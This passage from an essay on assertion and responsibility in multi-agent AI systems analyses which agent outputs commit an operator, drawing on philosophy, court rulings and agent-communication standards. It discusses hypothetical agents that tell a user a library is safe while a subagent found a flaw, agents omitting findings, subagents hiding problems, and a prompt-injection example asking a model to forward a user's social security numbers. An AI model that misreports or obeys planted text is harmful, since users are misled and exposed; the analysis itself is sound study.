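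If the operator bears the consequences of a false answer, perhaps the operator is the one asserting it. Philip Nickel proposed a view of this kind in 2013. In his example, which Williams and Bayne retell, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to a shop for a bag of flour, and he is responsible for what she says there. Nickel holds that responsibility for artificial speech likewise lies with people or companies, "or with nobody at all".

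Mitchell Green and Jan Michel apply the idea to a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. The department implicitly endorses what the system writes, so the fines are the department's. Chirag Arora's version is broad enough to include talking clocks. The main attraction of all these views is that the speaker can give reasons and suffer sanctions, and no one first has to show that the machine has a mind.

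One problem Williams and Bayne raise is that a general-purpose chatbot often has no clear principal. A father who sends his daughter to ask for something knows what he sent her to ask for, but nobody at an AI company has any particular sentence in mind. A police department that has endorsed its system's outputs in advance is a better candidate. They argue that this is a special case, and few companies would endorse everything a general chatbot might write.

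This is a serious problem if a principal has to endorse what its proxy says, but less serious on Lackey's and Marsili's accounts, which require the proxy to have authority. Philip Morris had never heard of disease X when its spokesperson made a claim about it. An operator that offers answers about software security has given its interface agent a similar job, whether or not it would endorse each answer. The problem remains for someone who runs a downloaded model on a laptop for private use. That person is both the operator and the only listener, and it would be odd to say they had told themselves that L is safe.

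The other problem is a dilemma that Williams and Bayne take from Butlin and Viebahn. Some proxies only pass words on, like a person who reads out someone else's script, but chatbots plainly do more than that. Other proxies are free to interpret their principal's views, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that such a proxy makes its own assertions about what the principal believes. If chatbots are proxies of this kind, we again have to show that they understand what they say and are open to sanction.

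Lackey would reject the second half of the dilemma, since she thinks that even a spokesperson with a lot of freedom asserts nothing herself when she speaks in her role. The computer that prints bank statements fits neither description, because it calculates each balance instead of reading from a script, but doesn't interpret the bank's beliefs. A chatbot has far more freedom in what it writes, so its operator runs a greater risk of having to answer for something unexpected, but that doesn't by itself make the chatbot a second speaker.

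### Speech that nobody answers for

Löhr thinks in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that proxy accounts leave too much unexplained. A responsibility gap occurs when people would normally hold someone responsible but there is no suitable person to blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, writing about machines that learn. In one of his examples, a lift that adjusts itself to traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift had learned.

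Löhr argues that speech creates its own responsibility gap. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, you owe it to that friend in particular to have spoken truly. He imagines a future version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that takes about a year to learn its owner's habits. When the owner orders chocolate through it, Amazon owes the chocolate, and Löhr agrees that Alexa is only a proxy. But suppose the owner tells Alexa to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect, and the manual warned that Alexa would make mistakes while it learned. According to Löhr, Amazon isn't responsible for this failure, or for Alexa wrongly saying that the sun is shining. Yet the owner seems to have a complaint against somebody. We could conclude that Alexa never really said anything, or we could broaden our notion of responsibility to include Alexa,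 as Löhr prefers.

But an operator can answer for a sentence it couldn't predict. A restaurant can't foresee which orders a trainee waiter will get wrong, but it still apologises for the mistakes. Few people would write to Amazon about a mistaken weather report, but that may be only because the mistake is too small to bother with. Löhr's example is more convincing when the owner's habits have trained the device for a year, because the owner then has some of the control. The operator in the library case doesn't have that excuse, because it chose the agents and their instructions.

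### Make-believe and toddlers

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) defends a view close to the first half of Löhr's dilemma, that chatbots don't really say anything. Mallory argues that, according to most theories of meaning, a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, because the chatbot has no intention to communicate and follows no linguistic conventions. But people evidently learn things from chatbots, which Mallory explains as make-believe. If someone says that the town of Crotone is in the arch of the Italian boot, nobody believes that Italy is a boot, but the pretence helps us find Crotone. In the same way, we treat a chatbot's text as the words of a character, and learn about the real world from what the character "says".

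On this view, users needn't be deluded. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write ELIZA, his early chatbot, so she knew it was only a program. She still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum thought such behaviour showed delusion, but Mallory thinks she was imagining.

Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism makes a chatbot too much like a calculator, differing only in how well it supports the pretence. Another objection is that someone who deploys L because of the chatbot's answer isn't pretending that L is safe. Mallory could say that the operator is answerable for supplying an unreliable aid to imagination, as a publisher is for a bad map. But a publisher is answerable for a map because the publisher presents the coastline as real. So even if the chatbot's side of the conversation is make-believe, the operator may be asserting something by offering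 the chatbot.

Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters". They compare them to a toddler who, when asked what she did today, says "zoo!" She doesn't fully understand assertion or its norms, but she is on the way to asserting that she went to the zoo. Some chatbots likewise have part of what assertion requires. In one experiment that Williams and Bayne cite, researchers found patterns in two language models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Altering these patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false, which suggests that the models have something a little like beliefs. On this view, meeting two of Butlin and Viebahn's three conditions also looks like partial success. The thermometer meets the same two, but it can't explain its readings or tell a story, so the case for calling it a proto-asserter is much weaker.

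Green and Michel deny that speech acts come in degrees, and call promising and asserting "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". Treating assertion as a matter of degree also creates a practical problem for a user who has relied on an answer. The user needs to know who has to defend the claim, and it doesn't help to learn that the chatbot partly does.

The proposal is more useful alongside the proxy view than as a replacement for it. Williams and Bayne say that the proxy view doesn't suit children, and the toddler indeed isn't speaking for her parents. But a company puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers. The chatbot could be a proto-asserter while the company makes a full assertion through it. If so, we can find out what the company is committed to without settling how much the chatbot understands.

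### What courts have decided

Courts have already had to settle such questions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the date of their ticket, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied, but got no refund.

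Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called the argument remarkable and rejected it. It held that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

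The tribunal treated the chatbot much as Ludwig treats a notice on a board, rather than as a spokesperson, which is a simpler way to attribute its statements to the company. The decision also counts against Löhr's claim that companies can't owe what speakers owe to particular listeners, because Air Canada owed a duty of care to Moffatt, who had relied on what it said. But the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline had been careless. A company that took reasonable care could still assert something false, and it would then have to correct the statement but might not have to pay damages.

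Liability alone also doesn't establish who spoke. A court can hold a dog's owner liable for a bite without finding that the owner did the biting. German courts have gone further, because the test under German law is whether a company has adopted a statement as its own. In September 2025, Hamburg's regional court issued an injunction over a post by the chatbot Grok on its X account (LG Hamburg, 2025). The post claimed that the campaign group Campact received a large share of its money from the federal government. heise online's *LG Hamburg* identifies xAI as the company behind Grok. The court held that the account's operator had adopted Grok's statements by presenting them there. It added that users would not discount the statements as machine output, since Grok describes its answers as based on facts.

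The most detailed reasoning comes from LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich. Two related publishers objected to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. When someone searched for one of them together with the German word for "scam", the overview began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It also connected the publishers with another company, though none of the linked pages did. In May, the court held that the overview was Google's own statement because it evaluated the search results in its own words, added claims that the sources did not contain, and came from an AI that only Google could control.

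Google replied that users can see the links and know they should check AI-generated text. The court compared these users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. If a headline makes a complete claim, the newspaper is liable for it even if the article inside corrects it. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) also compares the overviews to newspaper articles, because they rewrite other people's words rather than just quoting them.

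The court also noticed something like Löhr's gap. The owners of the linked websites had not made the false claims, so the publishers could not sue them. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, the publishers might have no remedy against anyone. Löhr would close such gaps by extending responsibility to the chatbot, but the court closed this one by attributing the statement to Google. This kind of injunction doesn't require a finding of fault. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal.

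Four days after the Munich judgment, Landgericht Berlin II (2026) reached a different result about the same feature. A perfume maker complained that AI Overviews mentioned its brands while directing users to cheaper imitations. According to a comparison of the two cases by the law firm SKW Schwarz (*KI Flash*, 2026), the court found that Google had not used the trademarks in its own commercial communication, and that a reasonably observant user would see a search tool that reflected other websites, with a link for every statement.

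SKW Schwarz notes that the rulings are compatible, since the Berlin case was about trademarks and the overview in that case stayed close to its sources. The rulings suggest that an operator is more likely to be the speaker when its system draws its own conclusion, such as "Library L is safe to deploy", than when it lists links to pages about L.

American defamation law also requires a public figure to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July, Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements from its AI, so the case can continue. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses Starbuck's theory for proving actual malice, which relies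 on incriminating statements a chatbot allegedly made about its own maker. A plaintiff who stresses that a chatbot makes things up weakens its statements as evidence of what the company knew, but a company that calls its chatbot unreliable has to explain why it offers the chatbot to the public as a source of information.

### Actual and apparent authority

The Air Canada tribunal could treat the chatbot as part of a website because both belonged to the same company. The law of agency is a better comparison when a chatbot makes a deal or belongs to someone other than the website's owner.

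Actual authority is what the principal has given the agent, expressly or by implication, while apparent (or ostensible) authority comes from what the principal leads outsiders to believe. A shop manager whose employer has privately forbidden her to give refunds has no actual authority to give them. But if the employer leaves her in charge of a desk marked "Refunds", a customer who doesn't know about the ban can rely on what she says about refunds.

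Apparent authority requires a reasonable belief that the agent has authority to speak for the principal, so a customer can't hold an airline to a chatbot's offer of a free aircraft. The belief also has to come from the principal's conduct, because agents can't create authority just by claiming to have it. If an unknown program emails a user and claims to speak for the operator, the operator isn't bound. The same claim in the operator's own chat window can bind the operator, since it chose to let that agent speak to users there. Because apparent authority depends on the user's belief and the operator's conduct, it doesn't matter whether the agent understands anything.

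### After a handoff

Now suppose the operator's interface agent can pass users to a separate security firm's agent. Both companies' agents work on the question about L, and the user sees a single conversation.

If the operator's agent only consults the firm's agent in the background and then writes the answer, the operator asserts that answer. Likewise, a garage makes its own assertion when it tells a customer that a part will fit, even if it asked the supplier first. If the operator's agent instead writes, "The security firm reports that L is safe," the operator asserts only that the firm reported this, and the user can ask the firm to defend the report.

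In an open handoff, the operator's agent writes, "You are now talking to the security firm's assistant," and the name on the screen changes. From that point the firm is speaking. The operator is still committed to what its own agent said earlier, and the firm can't retract that. The operator may also have asserted something about the firm. If the operator's agent wrote, "They have checked L thoroughly," the user can hold the operator to that.

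The firm's agent often answers in the same window and under the same name, much as call centre staff answer the phone in a client's name. The user reasonably takes the reply to be the operator's. Since the operator's own conduct led the user to think so, the reply counts as the operator's under the rule of apparent authority. A contract between the two companies may make the firm pay for its mistakes, but the user has never seen it, and it can only settle which company ultimately bears the cost.

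Claims can also pass from one company to the other. Suppose the operator's agent sends the firm's agent the summary "No known unpatched vulnerabilities were found" before an open handoff. The firm's agent then tells the user, "L has no known unpatched vulnerabilities, so you can deploy it." If the user asks how it knows, the agent can refer to the operator's search, as Brandom's account allows. But the firm has made the claim itself and has to retract it when B's report turns up. The firm would have committed itself to less if its agent had written, "The previous assistant told us that it found none."

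The firm's agent might also say something about the operator, such as "Your provider will compensate you if L turns out to be unsafe." After an open handoff, the user knows that this statement comes from another company. It binds the operator only if the operator gave the firm the power to make such promises or led the user to think it had. Telling the user at the handoff that "They can help you with technical questions" would not be enough, but "They will settle everything with you from here" might be.

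## Which output speaks for the system

An operator may have to answer for what its service tells users, but the service's agents may write things that it never tells them. In the library case, the agents wrote three reports, a summary and a message, and a log kept copies of them all. In which of these texts did the service tell the user something?

Each of the three accounts of group assertion supplies a test. On Ludwig's account, the user must recognise the text as coming from someone who speaks for the service. On Lackey's and Marsili's accounts, the writer must have the authority to commit the service on that subject and be using it. On an account based on Gilbert's work, the text must express a view that the agents have openly and jointly committed themselves to. Here, "the system's assertion" means one that commits whoever stands behind the service, whether that is the software or the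 operator.

### What the agents tell one another

Subagent B sends the orchestrator a message that L has one confirmed, unpatched vulnerability. If software can assert anything, this looks like an assertion, because the orchestrator can request B's evidence and B can cite the entry in the issue tracker. But the message is addressed to the orchestrator, so it is not an assertion by the system to anyone outside it. Similarly, when an engineer tells her manager that a bridge has rusty bolts, she has asserted it to her manager, but her firm has not told the public.

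B's report is therefore an internal assertion, made by one part of the system to another. It fails all three tests for an external assertion, because the user never hears from B, the orchestrator authorised B only to report back, and the three subagents have not communicated with each other. A's report about the database and C's report that the scan timed out are internal for the same reasons. B's report still matters, because a service that found the flaw and still called L safe would be more to blame than one that never looked.

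OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the models behind ChatGPT should behave, shows how a system can separate internal and external messages. In the October 2025 version, each message has a role, such as "user", "assistant" or "tool", and may also have a recipient. When the model asks a program to run some code, its message has the role "assistant", as a reply to the user would, but the recipient is the program. Users typically see only their own messages, the assistant's replies and sometimes messages to and from tools. So we can't tell from the role "assistant" alone whether the model was talking to the user.

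The model can sometimes choose the recipient, but the application always sets the role. Similarly, a subagent might address a note to the user, but that doesn't give it the authority to speak for the service.

Some internal messages are not even sincere. When teammates argue for rival theories of a bug, one might write "The cache is at fault" because that is its assigned theory, without having concluded anything. Developers' honesty rules have to allow for this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends its models to have, sets high standards of honesty for Claude but makes an exception for "performative assertions". The commentator Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, explains these as playing devil's advocate or another character. A sincere assertion is the speaker's own claim that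 something is so. If a summarizer copies the teammate's sentence into a list of findings, it turns a performative assertion into a sincere one even though nobody has checked the cache.

### The summary

The summarizer writes "No known unpatched vulnerabilities were found" for the interface agent. While the summary stays inside the system, it is another internal assertion, like a carefully drafted press release that the company hasn't issued yet.

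In Claude's Research feature, however, the user receives the lead agent's combined report, so the same sentence in that report would be the system's assertion. Whether it counts as the system's assertion depends on who presents it to whom, not on the stage at which an agent wrote it.

The interface agent could also have written, "Our research agent found no known vulnerabilities." This would hardly reduce what the service is committed to, whereas attributing the claim to an outside security firm would. Similarly, a garage that tells a customer "Our workshop found nothing wrong with the brakes" can't later say that this was only the workshop's opinion.

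### The reply

"Library L is safe to deploy" easily passes two of the tests. The user asked a question in the service's chat window, and the answer appeared in the usual place for the service's answers. The operator had set up the interface agent to answer such questions.

The message fails the test of joint commitment because the subagents haven't agreed to it or even seen it. A defender of Gilbert's account might appeal to an advance commitment among the people who run the operator, but then the verdict would not depend on any agreement among the agents.

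Who composed the words also matters little. Under the 2025 Model Spec, developers can give a model earlier "assistant" messages to continue from that the model never wrote. If the operator showed one of those messages to the user as the service's answer, it counts as the service's assertion, even if an employee typed it.

Sometimes the user never sees the model's own words. OpenAI notes that some developers build its models into other software, which typically needs output in a precise format. A model might write only "vulnerable: false", and the operator's website might turn that into a green tick beside L. If the website explains that a tick means "no known vulnerabilities", then the tick, rather than the model's output, which only a program reads, commits the service to that claim to the user.

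In applications built on OpenAI's models, the model cannot determine whether there is a user other than the developer, or what that user sees. An agent in that position can hardly intend to inform a particular person. This is another reason to judge external assertion by how the operator has set up the system rather than by the agent's intentions, which Lackey's definition relies on.

### Progress notes and visible reasoning

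While the agents work, the user's screen may show "Searching the issue tracker" or "Reading three reports". Ordinary program code may produce these lines, but the operator designed the display to tell users what the service is doing, and users recognise it as the service's. If nothing was searching the tracker, the user could complain, as a passenger could if a departure board showed "Boarding" for a locked gate. So progress notes are assertions by the system, but narrow ones. "Searching the issue tracker" implies nothing about what the tracker contains. "No vulnerabilities found so far" is riskier. It can be true while B is still working, but a user who stops reading then may leave with the wrong answer.

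Many models write reasoning text before they answer, and it contains guesses, suppositions and answers that they later reject. A model might write, "Perhaps version 2.3 fixed the flaw. Then L would be safe," and then find that version 2.3 didn't fix it. If a user asked how it knew that L was safe, it could properly reply, "I was only considering it." By Marsili's test, the model never asserted that L was safe.

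OpenAI's treatment of such text fits this conclusion. The 2025 Model Spec describes a "hidden chain-of-thought message" that guides the model's behaviour but that users and developers don't see, except potentially as a summary. OpenAI says it hides this message partly for competitive reasons and partly because it may include reasoning about answers that would break the company's rules. Since the second reason is part of why OpenAI withholds the text, the company is clearly not offering it as an answer.

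A summary of the reasoning is a new text that the service produces for the user. A line such as "Compared the database with the issue tracker" is a claim about what the model did, and it is false if the model made no such comparison. "Considered whether L might be safe" commits the service to having considered the question but not to any answer.

The reasoning might also contain the truth when the answer doesn't. Suppose the user opens the reasoning panel and reads, "B found a vulnerability, but the summary lists none, so I will go with the summary." The service still hasn't told the user about the vulnerability, just as a car salesman hasn't told a customer about a fault if the customer overhears him mention it to a colleague. But the user now has good evidence that the answer was careless, as the customer has good evidence that the sales pitch was dishonest.

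### Delivered files

If the user asked for a written security review, the interface agent might reply "Here is the review" and attach a document. This presents the document as the service's answer, so the statements in it are the system's. In the same way, a surveying firm is committed to a report it sends with a covering letter. If B wrote the section on the issue tracker, B's internal assertion becomes an external one when the agent delivers the document.

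Files also contain a lot that nobody asserts. Program code is mostly instructions to a computer, although it can include comments for other programmers that may be false, such as "the input has already passed the safety check". If a folder of background material includes an advertisement in which L's makers call it the most secure library in the world, the service has supplied the advertisement without endorsing it. If B's rough notes end up in the folder by accident, nobody has presented them as part of the answer.

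A file can contradict the message that comes with it. If the agent writes "L is safe to deploy, details attached" and page 14 of the attached review describes a confirmed vulnerability, the system has made both statements and contradicted itself. It can't treat page 14 as a correction to the message, just as Google could not rely on the links in its AI Overviews in the Munich case.

### The log, and what can count against a company

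Most of a log is like the court stenographer's transcript, in that a program copies each message as an agent sends it. B's report is in the log because B sent it to the orchestrator, not because anyone was telling the user something. The logged report fails the tests for the same reasons as before.

Some entries are not copies, however. The 2025 Model Spec recommended taking precautions before irreversible actions, including documenting actions clearly and making them easy for authorised people to monitor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomes the October 2026 version's new section on supporting human oversight, which includes making the model's actions legible. An agent that writes "Ran the scan; it timed out" for the people who monitor it is making an assertion to them. If C had written "Scan complete", it would have misled the operator without telling the user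 anything.

Companies' internal records differ in much the same way. An email from one engineer to another about defective brakes is an assertion by its writer, not by the server that stores a copy. Board minutes are closer to an act of the company, because boards commonly approve the minutes of their previous meeting. But the board approves them as a record of the meeting. If the minutes read "Ms Okafor reported that the brakes are defective", the board has confirmed that she reported it, not that she was right. Neither document is a statement to customers about the brakes.

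A customer who had an accident would still want to use that email in court. In the United States, Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers such use. Normally, the hearsay rule stops a party from using an out-of-court statement to prove that the statement is true. Rule 801(d)(2) does not count certain statements as hearsay when one party offers them against the other. Against a company, these include statements that the company adopted, statements by someone it authorised to speak on the subject, and statements that an employee made, while still working there, about a matter within the scope of the job. If brakes were the engineer's job, her email can be used against the company even though nobody authorised her to speak for it.

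The drafters deliberately did not require authority to speak. According to the advisory committee's notes, courts had usually excluded such statements under the older approach, since few employers hire people to make damaging statements. The committee also noted that a company's books and records can be used against it whether or not it meant to show them to outsiders.

The law can therefore treat a text as evidence against a company without treating it as something the company told the public. B's report belongs in that category, although the comparison isn't exact, because the rule defines a statement as a person's assertion and B isn't a person. A court might need to admit the log on another basis, for example as the output of a demonstrably reliable machine. On any basis, the log would be evidence of what the service had found, not of what it had told the user.

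The verdicts for the library case and its variations are as follows.

| Output | Recognisable as the service speaking? | Authority to tell the user this? | Joint commitment of the agents? | The system's assertion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagents' reports | No | No, only the orchestrator | No | No, internal assertions |
| Summary | No, unless delivered | No, unless delivery is part of the job | No | Not while it stays inside |
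| Interface agent's message | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Progress notes | Yes | Yes, about the work | No | Yes, about what the service is doing |
| Visible reasoning | Not as an answer | No | No | No, but a summary of it may assert what the model did |
| Delivered file | Yes, if presented as the answer | Yes | Only if the agents approved it together | Yes, apart from quoted or stray material |
| Log | No | No | No | No, but it can be evidence |

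If assertion required joint commitment, a system with an orchestrator and subagents would almost never assert anything, and its users would have nobody to challenge. It seems better to treat joint commitment as one way for a team to have a view of its own, and authority as the test of whether the system has asserted something.

The answers about recognition depend on what users think. Judges have had to make assumptions about this, as the Munich and Berlin courts did about Google's AI Overviews. An experiment could show people the same false sentence in a reply, a reasoning panel, a file and a log, then ask who told them this and whom they would ask to correct it.

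### Whatever reaches the user?

Treating whatever reaches the user as the system's assertion gives the wrong result in several cases, although this rule would be simpler and users could apply it without knowing how the operator had configured its agents.

A fault might send the whole log to the user's screen. The user could then read B's report, but the service would not have told the user about the vulnerability. Someone who finds a company's confidential memo on a train may learn a lot from it, but the company hasn't informed that passenger of anything. The simple rule would even help a careless operator, which could point to the leak and claim that it had disclosed the flaw. (If the leaked text looked like an ordinary reply, the operator might still be responsible for it because of apparent authority.)

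The rule also fails for quotations. If the interface agent writes, "The other company's scanner printed 'no issues detected'," and the scanner did print that but missed the flaw, the agent has said nothing false, though it may have misled the user. But "The scanner confirms that L has no issues" would be false, because only something true can be confirmed.

OpenAI's rules on quoted text cover which instructions a model should follow, not whether the text is true. By default, quotations and tool outputs have no authority, so the model shouldn't obey instructions it finds in them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a clarification in October 2025 allows models to treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority in some cases, when this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. A scanner's output may be excellent evidence about L even if the model should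 ignore any commands in it.

Outsiders can plant text for an agent to find. In an example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for help with an email about it. The article ends with a request to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward any matches to a stranger. The model should help with the email, mention the request and ask whether the user wants it carried out. In doing so, the model reports the outsider's request without adopting it.

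The result is different if an agent accepts the planted text. Suppose an outsider posts "All flaws fixed, L is now certified secure" in the issue tracker, and the interface agent then tells the user, "L is certified secure." The service has asserted this, even though an outsider wrote the original sentence. Similarly, a company has to retract its statement if its spokesperson believes a forged memo and repeats it at a press conference. The simple rule treats this case the same as one in which the outsider breaks into the chat window and posts the sentence there, but in that case the operator could disavow the sentence because nobody with authority said it.

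It also overlooks assertions to other people. An agent might report the flaw to L's developers on the operator's behalf while the interface agent tells the user that L is safe. Although the report never reaches the user, the system has still asserted it, and so has told two parties incompatible things.

More accurately, the system asserts a claim when someone authorized to speak for it uses that authority to present the claim as true to someone outside the system.

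### When the reply goes beyond the summary

In the library case, only the interface agent claimed that L was safe to deploy. That claim is still the system's assertion if the operator allows the interface agent to answer questions about software security. Spokespersons can say things no one has told them, as Philip Morris's did about disease X, and a bad answer within their authority is still the organization's assertion. If the operator had told the agent only to pass on summaries, apparent authority would probably bind the operator anyway.

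The agent could instead have said less than it knew. If it had seen B's report and written only "The public database has no entry for L," its assertion would have been true, but the agent would have misled the user as Nicotella misled its customers about the e-cigarette.

Developers' rules on honesty apply to this step, but they concern what each model does, so every model in a team can be honest about what it knows while the team gives a false answer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on 29 October 2026 that organises the rules around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An interface agent that has read only the summary doesn't know that L is safe,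 so it shouldn't tell the user so without qualification. It could honestly say "The summary I received lists no known vulnerabilities", but the user would still be badly informed, because another agent in the same system had found one.

In the 2025 version, a model that delegates work must hold its subagents to the same limits on what they may do. Mowshowitz notes that under the 2026 version, the model also must not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. So an orchestrator that may not tell the user something false presumably may not instruct the interface agent to say it either. It is less clear whether this rules out withholding B's report from the interface agent, as Hyska's executive withholds information from the spokesperson. OpenAI also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026. In the spirit of that section, the message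 should have included the fact that C's scan never finished.

An operator could measure how often a system's answers depart from its subagents' findings. It could sample finished tasks, list every claim in each final message, and check whether the subagents' reports support the claim, support only a weaker one, or contradict it. It would need to count omitted findings separately, because a message can leave out something important without saying anything false. In the library case, the message's only claim has no support in the reports and conflicts with B's, and the message omits both B's finding and C's failure.

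This comparison would miss anything the subagents themselves left out. In the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, some agents that saw a problem signed off their work without mentioning it. To catch such cases, an operator would have to compare the reports with transcripts of the subagents' work.

### When customers can read the log

If an operator lets business customers read the log, a customer could find B's report there after the interface agent has said that L is safe. The system would not have contradicted itself, because giving someone access to a record doesn't turn everything in it into an assertion. If a landlord tells a tenant that the boiler is safe, and a folder open to all tenants contains an inspector's warning about it, the landlord has still made only one claim about the boiler. The folder is evidence that the claim is false and that the landlord could have known.

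The availability of the report doesn't change what the interface agent said. The operator might argue that it informed the customer because the report was there to read, and this might affect who should bear the loss, especially if the customer's security team reads the log every day. But it would be unreasonable to expect customers to search thousands of lines for a correction to a one-line answer, since they presumably used the service to avoid that kind of work.

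If the operator tells customers, "The log contains our full findings, and you should rely on it," it presents those findings as its own. B's report then becomes the system's assertion, and the system has contradicted itself.

A customer can also cause this by asking a question. If the customer pastes B's report into the chat and asks "Is this correct?", and the interface agent answers "Yes", the system has asserted that L has the vulnerability, because the question supplies the content of the "Yes". The agent should also withdraw its earlier answer.

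### Two answers from a team of equals

In a team of equals with no designated speaker, two agents might post in the user's chat. One might write, "L is safe to deploy," while the other writes, "Don't deploy L. It has a confirmed, unpatched vulnerability."

On Gilbert's account, the team has no view to express, because its members haven't settled on one. On Ludwig's account, nobody has the role of speaking for the team, so the user can't recognise anyone in that role. Neither point shows that the system has asserted nothing, because the operator allowed both agents to answer a customer in its own chat window. If two assistants in a shop give a customer different deadlines for returns, the shop can't reply that it has no view on returns, because it has given two answers and has to withdraw one.

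The authority account gives the same result for the two agents. If the operator authorised both to answer users, both answers are the system's, so the system has contradicted itself. If it authorised neither but displayed their answers as ordinary replies, the user can reasonably treat both as the service's. In the meantime, the user would be wise not to deploy L.

Labels could change which claims a service is committed to. When a clinic publishes two doctors' opinions under their own names, patients understand that the clinic is not endorsing both. If a chat similarly labeled two posts as the views of separate agents, the service would be committed to the claim that the agents hold those views, and perhaps that each has looked into the question, but not to the truth of either view.

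The agents could also write one message together: "We disagree about L. One of us found a confirmed vulnerability in the issue tracker, and the other checked only the public database." They could all accept this openly, so it could meet even Gilbert's conditions. It would help the user more than a vote, which could hide that only one agent had looked in the right place.

It also matters whether the user is outside the system. A programmer who runs an agent team in Claude Code gives the agents their task and can write to any of them directly. Their answers to her are more like staff reports to a manager than a company's statements to a customer, and staff can disagree in front of their manager without the company contradicting itself. If she then tells a client that L is safe, she is the one asserting it, and the client can ask her how she knows.

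## Formal rules for who is bound by an agent's message

People in an office can usually tell whether a colleague is talking to them or to a client, but a program that tracks what a service owes its users needs explicit rules. Computer scientists started writing such rules in the 1990s, for agents much simpler than today's. Some defined an assertion by what the sending agent believes, and others by what it owes the receiver.

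### Informing as a state of mind

FIPA (2002), a standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, defines 22 kinds of message that one agent can send another. The closest to an assertion is "inform". When agent i informs agent j that p, the definition requires the following:

- Precondition: Bᵢp ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼp ∨ Uifⱼp)
- Intended effect: Bⱼp

Bᵢp means that i believes p. Bifⱼp means that j believes either p or its opposite, and Uifⱼp means that j is unsure but leans one way. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". So the sender i must believe p, and must not believe that the receiver j already has a view on p. The intended effect is that the receiver believes p, but this depends on how far it trusts the sender.

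When subagent B informs the orchestrator that L has an unpatched vulnerability, B must believe this and must not think that the orchestrator already believes or disbelieves it. B doesn't have to check what the orchestrator believes.

The condition about the receiver makes sense for agents that send messages only to change one another's beliefs, but it is too strict for assertion. If a user writes, "I'm sure L is safe, but please confirm," and the interface agent answers, "Yes, it's safe," the agent has made an assertion even though the user already believed L was safe.

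FIPA also has rules for passing messages on. Suppose agent i asks agent j to inform a third agent that p. Under "strong" proxying, j must believe p itself. Under "weak" proxying, j needn't believe p, but can then only tell the third agent that i intends to inform it of p. Neither rule fits Lackey's department chair. She can disagree with the hiring plans she presents, and by presenting them she makes the department's statement rather than just reporting that the department would like to make one.

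### Beliefs that nobody can check

*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) recounts a more basic objection that Munindar Singh and Michael Wooldridge each raised in 1998. If the meaning of a message depends on the sender's beliefs, outsiders can't tell whether a program follows the standard. For example, if someone connects an old booking program to other agents and has it send "inform" messages, nothing in the standard determines when the program believes that a flight is full.

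Vieira and colleagues answer this for one programming language, AgentSpeak. Each AgentSpeak agent stores a list of beliefs that changes as it perceives things and receives messages, so its beliefs are precisely defined. The researchers acknowledge that their solution formally applies only to AgentSpeak agents. A language model has no such list. An operator could make a model keep one, but the model might not believe what it wrote there.

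Singh instead defined messages by the public commitments they create. At an auction, a bidder who raises a hand owes the price regardless of what the bidder was thinking, and everyone in the room can see the hand. If assertions work the same way, an observer can check an agent's commitments by reading its messages and the rules that apply to them. This is close to Shapiro's point that commitment comes from the norms of a practice.

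### Debtor, creditor and content

In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). The debtor x is responsible to the creditor y for p holding, and G is the group whose norms apply and which settles disputes between x and y. An assertion commits the speaker to what it states.

Suppose the interface agent tells the user, "I'll scan L again by Friday." Six things can happen to this commitment.

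| Operation | What it does | Who can perform it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor becomes committed | Usually the debtor, by saying something or taking on a role | The agent says it will scan L |
| Discharge | The debtor has done what it owed | It happens through the act itself, since saying "done" isn't enough | The scan runs |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | The debtor, if the group's rules allow it | The agent reports that the scanner is broken |
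| Release | The debtor no longer owes anything, but has neither succeeded nor failed | The creditor or the group | The user no longer needs the scan |
| Delegate | Someone else becomes the debtor | The new debtor or the group | A security firm takes on the scan |
| Assign | Someone else becomes the creditor | The current creditor, if authorised, or the group | The user's colleague takes over the project |

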